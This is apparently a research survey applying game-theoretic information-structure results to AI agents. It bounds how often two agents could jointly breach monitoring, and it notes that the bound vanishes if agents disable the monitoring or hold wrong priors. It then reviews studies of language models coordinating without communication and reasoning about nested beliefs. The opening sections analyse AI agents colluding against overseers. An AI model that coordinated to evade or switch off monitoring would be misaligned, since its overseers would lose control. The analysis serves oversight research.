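The analyst needs to know the payoffs only roughly to set the limit of 30%. The limit still holds if the loss is at least 2 and the state is good at most 20% of the time. Rare exceptions raise it only slightly. Suppose an agent has unknown aims in one case out of a hundred and may then do anything. The inequality still applies in the other 99 cases, so the limit rises to at most 31%. The other agent need not be rational, because each agent's limit comes from its own inequality alone. In the email game, by contrast, a far rarer exception could stop all coordination.

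It is harder to say whether AI agents lose anything comparable to what they gain. An agent that does not mind being shut down may lose almost nothing when a breach fails. The limit disappears if the loss is 0.25 or less. It also disappears if the agents can switch off the monitoring, because the probability of 0.2 is then no longer fixed.

The agents must also start from the same prior probabilities as the analyst. If they correctly understand how their signals depend on the state, but believe it is good with probability 0.3 when the true probability is 0.2, they can act up to 37% of the time. If they believe the probability is 0.5, the limit is 60%, and at two thirds or more they can always act. Copies of one model may well share a prior, but that prior can still be wrong. Agents that have encountered the same kind of monitoring thousands of times in training are more likely to have the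 right prior than agents in a new deployment.

Equilibrium play also requires that an agent know what its signals mean and how the other agent responds to them. Small mistakes again cause small changes. An agent whose attempts lose it an average of as much as 0.02 per game can act 31% of the time. But some language models in the prisoner's dilemma acted on similarity scores even after learning that the scores were random. An agent that treats an uninformative signal as favorable evidence can act far more often than 30% of the time.

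Programs that read each other can break limits of this kind, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. But they don't change the 30% limit in the game of acting and holding, because a player can always get 0 by submitting a program that holds. Her average payoff in a program equilibrium therefore cannot be negative, which gives the same inequality as before.

The analysis also covers only one encounter. An agent that expects to face the same monitoring again might act now, even if it expects to lose by doing so, to learn how the monitoring works.

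Finally, the theorem assumes that learning takes no effort. In *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, Denti and Ravid (2023) study agents that choose what to learn when learning does take effort. Such an agent will not bother to tell two situations apart if the same action is best in both. This rules out the exact limit of 30%, because an agent that only breaks even by acting when the light is on could do just as well by holding without looking. If the light comes on slightly less often in the bad state, acting is strictly better than holding when it is on, so the agents can get as close to 30% as they like. Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, the effort of learning rules out almost no behaviour in this sense.

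It does affect how well the agents do. An agent that acts 29% of the time and succeeds in every good case gains only 0.02 on average, so it won't look at the light if looking would lower its payoff by more than that. Agents that must give up some payoff to investigate their monitoring will therefore stay further below the limit.

### Auctions and airlines

Economists have applied these methods most fully to auctions. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2017) characterises the lowest winning bids possible across all information structures and equilibria.

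In a simple example, two bidders compete for an item worth the same amount v to both, where v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If both know v, competition pushes the price up to v, so the average price is 50. If neither learns anything about v, both bid 50. Other kinds of information can lower the average price, but not below a certain limit.

Suppose a bidder raises all her bids below some level b to b. In every auction where the winning bid w would have been below b, she would now win and pay b. She would gain v − b in those she used to lose, and overpay by b − w in those she used to win. In equilibrium neither bidder can profit from this, so each bidder's expected gain is at most her expected overpayment. Adding these inequalities for the two bidders shows that, over all auctions with a winning bid below b, the average of v − b is at most the average of b − w.

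If the winning bid is always a fraction c of the value, take b to be c times some value x. Over the auctions below that level, v averages x/2 and w averages cx/2, so the condition is

x/2 − cx ≤ cx − cx/2,

which means c is at least 1/3. Bids that follow a different pattern cannot bring the average price any lower. The seller therefore gets at least 16.67 on average, whatever the bidders know.

The bidders reach this minimum if each privately learns a number, the value is the higher of the two numbers, and the numbers are independent with a suitable distribution. Each then bids a third of her number. A bidder with a low number bids cautiously even though the item may be worth much more. She would gain nothing by bidding more, because the higher price would exactly cancel the benefit of winning more often. This matches the general finding of Bergemann and colleagues that, at the minimum, bidders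 are indifferent between their own bids and all higher ones.

The limit could help an authority that suspects AI bidders of collusion. Competing bidders with unusual information might produce an average price of 20 but could not produce one of 10, so the authority would have to look for another explanation for an average of 10, such as a binding agreement, an expectation of future auctions or mistakes.

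Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, work in the opposite direction, inferring what the items were worth from observed bids. In the example above, suppose the highest possible value is unknown and winning bids average 20. The average value must then be at least 20, or the bidders would lose money, and at most 60, or they would bid more. Tamer and colleagues use the whole distribution of bids, which can narrow the range. In one of their examples, their range is half as wide as the one from a general limit like that above. Their method works even if the bidders had different information in each auction, because a mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is itself a Bayes correlated equilibrium. They illustrate it with data from auctions of offshore oil rights in the United States.

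Behaviour can also reveal something about what the players knew. In *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026) examined which airlines served 1,810 American routes in early 2019. They tested whether an airline with a hub at one end of a route knew both its own profitability and its rivals'. If so, the airlines' entry decisions should lie within the Bayes correlated equilibria for that information. Han and colleagues divided the routes into 16 types and rejected the hypothesis for two types under a strict statistical correction and for seven under a less strict one. All the rejections were in large markets or markets where hub airlines had a strong presence.

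The same check would apply to the agents that act or hold. An agent that acts 28% of the time cannot have seen the result of a 95% accurate test, because the limit would then be 24.5%. But this conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs and priors, so an overseer who sees more action than expected may have misjudged the agent's aims rather than its information.

### Signals that reveal nothing about the facts

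The light in the example links the agents' actions and also reveals something about the state, but some signals only link actions. A rule for recommendations is *belief-invariant* if an agent learns nothing about the facts or the other agents' information from its own recommendation. Under such a rule, agents that know only the prior probability of 0.2 would act equally often in both states. At most one attempt in five would succeed, so with a loss of 2 or even 0.5, they would never act. The agents in the example therefore act only because they have information about the monitoring.

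In other games, such links matter a great deal. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, begin with a game in which two players each choose left or right without knowing which of two equally likely states holds. Both get 1 if they choose the same side in the first state or different sides in the second, and 0 otherwise. Without any signals, they average 1/2 whatever they do.

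Now suppose a mediator recommends the same side to both players in the first state and opposite sides in the second, with a coin toss deciding which side each player gets. Each player is equally likely to hear "left" or "right" in either state, so only the two recommendations together reveal the state. Yet the players succeed every time. An overseer who inspected each agent's messages separately would see only random recommendations, and might wrongly conclude that the agents could not base their joint behaviour on the state.

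The players can reach the same result without a mediator if what they know changes slightly. Morris and Ui let a random whole number determine the state. With a small probability ε, the number is 0, and then Player 1 is certain to choose left and Player 2 wants to choose differently from her. Odd numbers give the first state and positive even numbers give the second. Player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4 and so on, while Player 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3 and so on. Within each pair, the lower number is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − ε), as in the email game.

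If Player 2 sees that the number is 0 or 1, then 0 is more likely, so he chooses right. If Player 1 sees that it is 1 or 2, then 1 is more likely, and she wants to match him, so she chooses right too. The reasoning continues through all the numbers, and the players succeed at every one. A similar chain of reasoning prevents all coordination in the email game, but here it doubles the average payoff from 1/2 to 1. So someone who predicted that two agents with no knowledge of the state would fail half the time could be completely wrong after a tiny change in the agents' beliefs.

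### A condition for surviving in every nearby game

Because no equilibrium of the original game without signals resembles this outcome, Morris and Ui test belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria instead. They call one robust if every sufficiently nearby game has a belief-invariant equilibrium close to it. In a nearby game, payoffs are almost always the same as in the original, and players almost always have nearly the same beliefs about the facts and each other, but their signals may be linked in ways the analyst doesn't know. This extends Kajii and Morris's test to games where players start with private information.

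Their condition uses a *potential function*, a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes her action. Not every game has one. In a game that does, the belief-invariant equilibria that maximize the potential's average value form a robust set, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to one of them. If only one equilibrium maximizes it, that equilibrium is robust by itself. In the game of left and right, both players always receive the same payoff, so that payoff is the potential. Only the mediator's rule raises its average to 1, so that rule is robust.

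Morris and Ui prove the result for a more general kind of potential, which assigns values to groups of actions and exists for every game. It follows that if a game has only one belief-invariant equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust.

For the two agents that may act or hold, the potential is 1 − L if both act in the good state. Otherwise, it is −L for each agent that acts. When the loss L is 2, the potential is negative if either agent acts. The robust prediction under every information structure is therefore that neither agent ever acts, although an agent could act up to 30% of the time in some equilibrium.

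With a loss of 0.5, the potential averages

0.5s − 0.5(w₁ + w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that each agent acts without success. Its highest average cannot be negative, since never acting gives 0. So w₁ + w₂ is at most s, which is at most 0.2, and the two agents' average frequency of acting is at most 0.2 + 0.1, or 30%. This is half the 60% that some equilibrium allows. As the loss rises towards 1, the limit under this condition falls to 20%, and just above 1 it drops to zero. The limit across all equilibria passes smoothly through 40% at the same point.

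An overseer who wants to know the worst that could happen should use the higher limits. The lower limits are better for predicting what agents will do when the overseer knows roughly what information they have but not how their signals are linked.

In the acting game, each agent has more reason to act if the other does. Morris and Ui show that if such a game has a potential, and only one ordinary equilibrium maximizes the average value of that potential, then that equilibrium is robust and needs no linked signals. In their numerical example, the gain from acting together shrinks from state to state while the loss from acting alone grows, and each player knows the state only to within one step. Always acting and never acting are both equilibria, but the robust equilibrium is a third one, in which players act in the early states and stop once acting is no longer risk-dominant.

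This condition is sufficient for robustness, but an equilibrium that fails it might still be robust. Earlier work by Oyama and Takahashi shows that a similar condition is also necessary for most games of this type with two actions and known payoffs. It is still unknown whether this is true when the players have private information.

### When two information structures are close

*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) examines how similar two information structures must be for agents to behave similarly under both. It counts two structures as close if, with high probability under each, the players have approximate common knowledge (common p-belief with p close to one) that their beliefs are nearly the same as under the other. The paper proves that this is the weakest notion of closeness that makes equilibrium outcomes change continuously in every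 game. Under any weaker notion, some game has outcomes that jump between structures that count as close.

The email game shows why similar beliefs alone are not enough for joint action. After many messages, a player's beliefs match those under perfect communication through many levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. But the players never have approximate common knowledge of this similarity, because each still thinks her last message is about as likely as not to have failed. A single message without confirmations does approach perfect communication as it becomes more reliable.

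The problem disappears under much the same conditions as in Kajii and Morris's test, such as independent signals, and when the players' signals are perfectly correlated. Call a structure simple if each player has finitely many types and each type holds a different belief about the facts. Bergemann and colleagues also prove that simple structures can approximate any structure as closely as desired. An analyst looking for the best or worst information can therefore limit the search to simple ones.

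Developers face a version of this problem when they use tests to predict how AI agents will behave together in deployment. Even when each agent's beliefs are nearly the same in both settings, the agents can behave quite differently in deployment if each suspects that the other may have seen something new, or that the other may suspect it of having done so.

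## Language models that must coordinate without talking

Agents with no prior agreement and no way to talk can still coordinate if one choice stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*. If two people can win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, most say heads, although the payoffs favour neither side. Heads works because each person expects the other to find it obvious.

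Two language models offered a prize for giving the same answer might both choose heads for either of two reasons. They may be so alike that each would have chosen heads without the prize, or each may predict the other's answer and try to match it. If they agree because they are alike, neither needs beliefs about the other, but the agreement may end when a different model replaces one of them. Models that predict each other can still match after such a change if each is right about what the other finds obvious.

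Researchers therefore compare two kinds of test. In *self-play*, an agent plays with itself or another instance of itself. In *cross-play*, agents from independent developers play together without prior agreement.

### A light with no agreed meaning

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) used both tests. Its main example is a game called Cat and Dog, in which Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob tries to name the animal from behind a wall. Alice moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which affects the pair's payoff. She can also remove the wall, which lowers their payoff by 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. If the game continues, Bob either names an animal, which adds 10 if he is right and subtracts 10 if he is wrong, or settles for 0.5.

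If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal, so the pair gets 10 − 5 = 5 for certain. The light could earn them 10, but nobody has told them whether "on" means cat or dog. If Alice thinks Bob will read the light as she intends with probability q, and he names an animal, using the light earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. With nothing to favour either meaning, q is one half, so she should remove the wall. Compared with the safe 5, a shared meaning gains the pair 5 and a mismatch loses them 15. This is the kind of risky coordination that small doubts destroy in the email game.

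Many leading models used the light even though the prompt explained cross-play and told them to aim for a high score in it. Hayler and colleagues asked each model 100 times what it would do in a given position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. As Alice they usually removed the wall, and as Bob they took the 0.5 if they saw only the light.

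Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" to mean cat, which worked when it played with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini, playing Alice, wrote that neither meaning was inherently preferable, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light as a warning about a dog and called this the natural convention.

The rules describe removing the wall as a reward of −5, which may have made the safe route look worse than it is. Hayler and colleagues observed that the models were strongly averse to this loss, even though accepting it leads to a guaranteed total of 5.

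Changing the wording also changed the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. A German translation made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game for 1.

### One model in both roles

A model that plays with a copy of itself has a better reason to use the light, because both copies might naturally give it the same meaning. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling each model that an identical copy of itself was playing the other role. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall about half the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%.

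If the light is on for both animals, Bob can't do better than taking the 0.5. Two instances of GPT-5.2 that play this way therefore average at most about 0.7 (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.5). They averaged 4.5 without the extra instruction, so giving them true information about their partner made the outcome worse.

A plausible explanation is that each Alice considers only the animal in front of her, without asking what she would have done if she had seen the other one. Turning the light on seems a natural way to announce a cat if she sees a cat, or a dog if she sees a dog. As in the email game, copies in different positions need a single rule that covers every position.

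More reasoning has mixed effects. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

All three removed the wall more often at high effort than at low effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, as it more often assumed a convention that nobody had established.

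A model that uses the light can still do well with its copies if it always gives the light the same meaning, so these percentages alone don't show how well the newer models would score in self-play. But an update may end that habit. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light, whereas in a later test Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Alice, scored 5 in all 20 of its games with four partners, a score that only removing the wall produces.

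### Failures in nine tasks

Hayler and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 in self-play on nine tasks, with 50 or 100 games per task. Each task has its own cutoff, and a score at or below it counts as a failure.

| Task | What the players have to do | Grok fails | GPT-5.2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Convey which animal Alice sees | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game, in which a convention can form | 4% | 16% |
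| Permuted signals | Do the same with buttons that send unknown signals | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Reveal a card through a choice of action | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same when two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long | 14% | 10% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column that meet in a cell that pays | 34% | 22% |
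| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with room for one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, though each player sees them in a different order | 2% | 2% |

They conclude that both models fail too often on all but the last two tasks. This is a strict standard, since Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions is two games out of 50. But the cutoff for Permuted Levers is lenient, because the players fail only if they never match in ten rounds. Grok's score in Cat and Dog, −0.75, is about what Bob would get by tossing a coin.

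Different models had similar trouble in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other a few hints. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to both a useful card and a useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would never point to a useless card, so it played the useless one and lost the game for both players.

### Programs that cover both roles

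In another set of tests, each model wrote the programs for both roles before the game began. This solves the problem that two copies of GPT-5.2 had, because the same model writes both the rule for when Alice turns the light on and the rule for how Bob reads it. The table gives the average scores in Cat and Dog.

| Author of the program | Both roles from one program | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
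|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

The average is 9.75 in tests of complete programs but −0.51 with programs by other models, so a developer who ran only the first kind of test would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. The middle column covers only three pairs of programs per model, but it shows that even programs by the same model can clash. Gemini's programs always agreed with each other, while Claude's usually did not.

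Many programs chose a meaning by putting the words in order. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each comes first in its pair. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" but the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok's most common program matched signals to answers in the order in which the prompt listed them. Gemini's matched them in alphabetical order, which reversed the pairing. DeepSeek's used the signal to report whether the answer had changed since the last round. Programs in this task averaged 96 on their own and 25 with programs by other models. Revealing the answer in every round would have guaranteed 50.

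Labels can help models coordinate when they all read them the same way. In the game Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and chooses A, B or C, and B leads to a safe payoff of 8. In the Fixed version, players can earn 10 every time by signalling card 1 with A and card 2 with C, or the reverse. Programs written by different models settled on the first code and averaged 9.53 together. In the original version, only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs used it while others still used A for card 1, and the average across models fell to 6.48, below the safe payoff of 8.

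### Naming the same city

Other researchers find that language models coordinate better than people. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. One group only had to give a valid answer, another won a reward for matching a partner's answer, and a third won a reward for giving a different answer from a partner's. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

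| | People | Two instances of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Players in the top row have no reason to think about a partner, so their agreement measures how alike they are. It is 21 percentage points lower between different models than between instances of one model. The reward for matching raises agreement by 14 points between instances of one model and by 16 points between different models. These gains are similar partly because different models had more room to improve. The reward closes a third of the gap to full agreement for instances of one model and a quarter for different models. Even by that measure, most of the benefit of trying to match remains when the partner is a different model.

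Individual answers also suggest that the models predict each other. They said 1 only 5.8% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. At that rate, two answers drawn from the whole group of models are both 1 about 62% of the time. Similarity alone cannot explain these matches, because the models rarely say 1 when they don't have to match.

Some models hardly adjusted to the instructions. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92% or 93% of the time under all three, including the one that rewarded different answers. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less often when told to match (79%) than when told simply to answer (89%).

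The prompts that offered a reward also told the models to think thoroughly, but the plain prompt did not, so longer thinking may explain some of the difference from the top row. It can't explain the gap between 72% and 27%, because both of those groups received the instruction.

Telling the models that they faced an identical copy raised agreement by only 1.7 points when they had to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when they had to differ. Neither effect was statistically significant. Here both copies are in the same position and need the same answer, so they avoid the mistake that GPT-5.2 made as Alice.

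Similarity makes coordination harder when the players have to choose differently. A player who picks one of the 26 letters at random will differ from any partner 96% of the time, but two identical programs that make no random choices will always pick the same letter. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement between instances of the same model was 27% when the models tried to differ in their own way, and 12% when they had to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two self-driving Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. The argument that copies will coordinate because they make the same choices therefore applies only to tasks in which the same choice is right for both.

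Whether models coordinate well enough to take a risk also depends on how much they lose from a mismatch. If two players agreed on the meaning of the light 72% of the time, they would far outperform people at naming cities but average only 4.4 in Cat and Dog, less than the 5 they would get by playing safe. At 53%, they would average 0.6.

### Questions that depend on culture

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those of about 50 people from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 questions. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players picked the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

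When the players only had to pick an answer, the models agreed more than people did. When the players had to coordinate, the models stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. People often chose options with cultural or personal meaning, while the models favoured structurally central options.

A short instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to people brought the models to or above the human level on both sets. General advice about what makes an option stand out had little effect. Models from the same family also agreed with each other more.

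More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so this habit leads to agreement only if both players see the same option first. Different models could share the habit, so the agreement it produces could persist after a change of model, but not after a change in how the question is presented.

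Aharon and colleagues also matched GPT-oss against recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Each player assigns every disk on a board to herself or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With the basic prompt, the smaller and larger versions of the model each averaged 28.5, but the human side averaged 18.8 with the smaller version and 32.0 with the larger one. Measuring only the model's own score would not reveal this difference.

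### Choices that explain themselves

Some actions have only one sensible meaning. In another game that Hayler and colleagues tested, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger, and only Alice knows which. She can jump, and Bob sees whether she does before deciding whether to pull. Alice would jump only if the lever released the trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that it is safe to pull. Programs written by several models found this solution, although agents trained by common trial-and-error methods usually end up with Alice never jumping.

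Models that played move by move also did well in Hint-Guess. One player shows a card from her own hand to point to a target card in her partner's hand. Sometimes the right hint looks nothing like the target. If she could have shown an exact match for her partner's other card and didn't, her partner can infer that she means the target. Hayler and colleagues paired four models with one another in four kinds of game. The guesser won every game in three of them and 92% of games in the hardest.

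The guesser has to work out why a sensible partner would show this card. This one step of prediction worked across models from four developers. However, the models may all have learned this method of giving hints from human conversation, so their success doesn't show that they could work out an unfamiliar method. The programs that models wrote for the same game did badly because they relied on alphabetical order or card positions instead.

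### Investors who may rush to sell

Payoffs can also guide a choice when neither action has a special label. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, a preliminary paper for a conference of the Bank for International Settlements, study 30 investors in a fund with 50 shares. Each can withdraw and get 1 for certain, or wait. If n of the 30 withdraw, each investor who waits gets on average

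2θ × (50 − n(1 + λ)) / (50 − n),

where θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and λ is the extra cost of selling the fund's assets early.

When λ is 0.25, an investor who expects everyone else to wait should wait if θ is above 0.5, but one who expects everyone else to withdraw should wait only if θ is above 0.76. Between these values, everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, though all 30 investors would be better off if everyone waited. The risk-dominant threshold, above which an investor should wait if each of the others is equally likely to wait or withdraw, is about 0.56.

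Anand and colleagues first used Q-learning programs as the investors, like those in the pricing experiments. When the payoff from waiting depended only on θ and on the other withdrawals, the programs switched from withdrawing to waiting near the risk-dominant threshold. When the return was instead all or nothing, with the same average, they kept withdrawing even when waiting was the better choice whatever the others did. A single Q-learning program with no other investors made the same mistake, so the risk of other withdrawals was not the cause. Small private errors in the programs' observations of θ also increased withdrawals and reduced agreement among the programs.

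Language models treated the two kinds of return the same way. With λ at 0.05, the risk-dominant threshold for θ is about 0.51, and investors run by OpenAI's o3-mini with no memory of earlier rounds stopped withdrawing at about that point. With λ at 0.35, the threshold is about 0.59. Those investors began to stop withdrawing at about 0.60, but some continued until θ passed 0.85.

An investor who ignored the others would switch at 0.5 for any λ, so the higher threshold suggests that o3-mini took other withdrawals into account. The sharp joint switch at low λ is weaker evidence, because all 30 investors ran on the same model with the same prompt. When λ rose, the threshold of another OpenAI model, 4o-mini, moved only about half as far as o3-mini's. In a market with both models, investors using one model would withdraw at some values of θ while those using the other waited.

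### Shared written principles

Developers may be unable to agree on what every signal means, but they could agree on general advice and put it in every agent's prompt. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles telling agents to avoid any convention they could replace with an equally good one, and any division of roles that would work equally well in reverse. The table compares average self-play scores with and without these principles.

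| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast without | Grok 4.1 Fast with | GPT-5.2 without | GPT-5.2 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.8 | 50.0 | 82.7 | 50.0 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 | −15.9 | −13.0 | −13.7 |

The principles ended failures in Cat and Dog but lowered payoffs in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where the players could have formed a convention over ten rounds but took the safe 5 every time. In the bridge game, Grok's average improved because the bridge stopped collapsing, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because the players often waited for each other to go first.

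The principles also worked in cross-play, when different models were paired. Pairs drawn from four models by different developers averaged 2.9 in Cat and Dog without the principles and scored 5 in every game with them. Examples of good play from three other tasks raised the average to 4.8, though some pairs still lost games. Each pair played only five games.

Programs gained less. In Cat and Dog, their average score when paired with programs written by other models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it fell from 9.53 to 7.10, because the principles discouraged the alphabetical code that had been working.

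The researchers also had a language model repeatedly revise the principles and keep the versions that scored best. The winning version tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several readings a partner might have. The search used only programs written by Grok on Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, but the winning version also helped Grok when it played move by move. It modestly improved cross-play between programs written by different models.

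In Cat and Dog, the principles should work even if only Alice has them. Any Bob who sees the animal can name it, so she doesn't need to know what he has read. Brittle Bridge is harder because one player has to go first, and a rule against arbitrary roles doesn't determine which one. Hayler and colleagues gave the principles to both players, so they did not test what happens when only one developer adopts them.

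A shared document could instead give the light a meaning, such as "on means cat". Suppose a share s of possible partners follow the document and the rest are equally likely to read the light either way. Using the light then gives an average payoff of 10 × s, which is higher than the safe option's 5 if more than half of partners follow the document. But each new game would need its own entry, and Alice would need a good estimate of the share of partners who had adopted the document.

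## Language models reasoning about beliefs and unreliable messages

In most of the games in the previous section, an agent has to guess only one thing about its partner, such as which city the partner will name. But in the email game, a player waits because of what the other player may believe about her beliefs, and the argument continues through a long chain of such reasoning. The argument predicts what language models will do only if they follow that chain or already know its conclusion.

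Nobody appears to have published a test of language models on the email game or on the older coordinated attack problem, a puzzle about two generals. In the closest experiments, researchers ask models about nested beliefs, match them against opponents that reason to a known depth, or tamper with the messages that models send each other.

### How much depth the email game needs

Game theorists often describe imperfect reasoners by their *depth*. A depth-0 player follows a simple rule. A depth-1 player makes the best reply to a depth-0 player, a depth-2 player makes the best reply to a depth-1 player, and so on.

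In the email game, a natural simple rule is to act whenever one knows the state is good. Suppose again that the good state has probability 0.9, each message fails with probability 0.01, and a player gains 1 if both act and loses 2 if she acts alone. A depth-1 Player 1 who has heard nothing back thinks it slightly more likely than not that her message failed, so she waits for a reply. A depth-2 Player 2 foresees this, so he waits for a second message confirming that his reply arrived. Each further level of depth makes one of the players wait for one more message.

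| Depth of both players | Player 1 acts after | Player 2 acts after | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reply | 1 message | 89.1% |
| 1 | 1 reply | 1 message | 88.2% |
| 2 | 1 reply | 2 messages | 87.3% |
| 3 | 2 replies | 2 messages | 86.5% |
| 10 | 5 replies | 6 messages | 80.6% |
| 100 | 50 replies | 51 messages | 32.6% |

Two players of depth k act together with probability 0.9 × 0.99^(k+1). Shallow reasoners therefore coordinate almost every time the state is good, and Rubinstein's result holds only in the limit of infinite depth.

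This depends heavily on the depth-0 player's simple rule. If that player tosses a coin instead, a depth-1 player expects to lose 0.5 by acting, even when she is certain the state is good. She therefore waits, and so does every deeper player. Depending on what the players regard as naive behaviour, one step of reasoning can be enough to end coordination, or a hundred can be too few.

A model that has encountered Rubinstein's proof can also apply its conclusion without working out any nested beliefs. A model that does badly on questions about nested beliefs might therefore still choose not to act.

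### Questions about nested beliefs

Psychologists usually test nested beliefs with stories. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a typical question: where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? The question names four levels of belief but may not require four levels of reasoning. If all four people watched the cake's last move and saw each other watching, the cake's location is common knowledge, so a reader can answer by saying where the cake is.

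A question about nested beliefs is harder when each level of belief depends on a different event. Suppose Ben sees the cake on the table and leaves, and Amy then moves it to a shelf. Amy thinks the cake is on the shelf because she moved it, but she thinks Ben believes it is on the table because he saw it there before he left. The email game is hard in this way because almost every message adds a level of knowledge.

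Few existing tests meet this standard. In Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions have a separate event for each level of belief. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer is also either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual location. Another test has published levels that run from two to six, and no statement above the third of these levels has a separate event for each level of belief. Its designers had concluded from it that language models match adults at this kind of reasoning.

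You et al. therefore wrote 1,000 new questions, 200 at each order from first to fifth, and checked that a separate event settles each level. The table shows how often four models answered correctly when asked directly.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
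| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The design of the questions may explain the slight rise at fifth order. The deepest belief always depends on one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck.

People also found the questions difficult. In a small pilot with three stories, they answered 33.3% of all questions correctly and 6.7% at fourth order, though they scored 41.7% on fourth-order questions that allowed a shortcut. They couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had the text available, so these results don't show that the models reason more deeply than people.

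The scores were also low because the models had to answer immediately. When the same four models could reason at length first, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. You and colleagues raised it further, to 83.2% and 85.8%, by having each model only list who saw what and who knew about it, and having an ordinary program work out the nested beliefs. The program correctly answered all 90 questions for which the researchers supplied correct lists. An agent that can write and run code could build such a program itself, so the number of levels of nested belief it could handle has no obvious limit.

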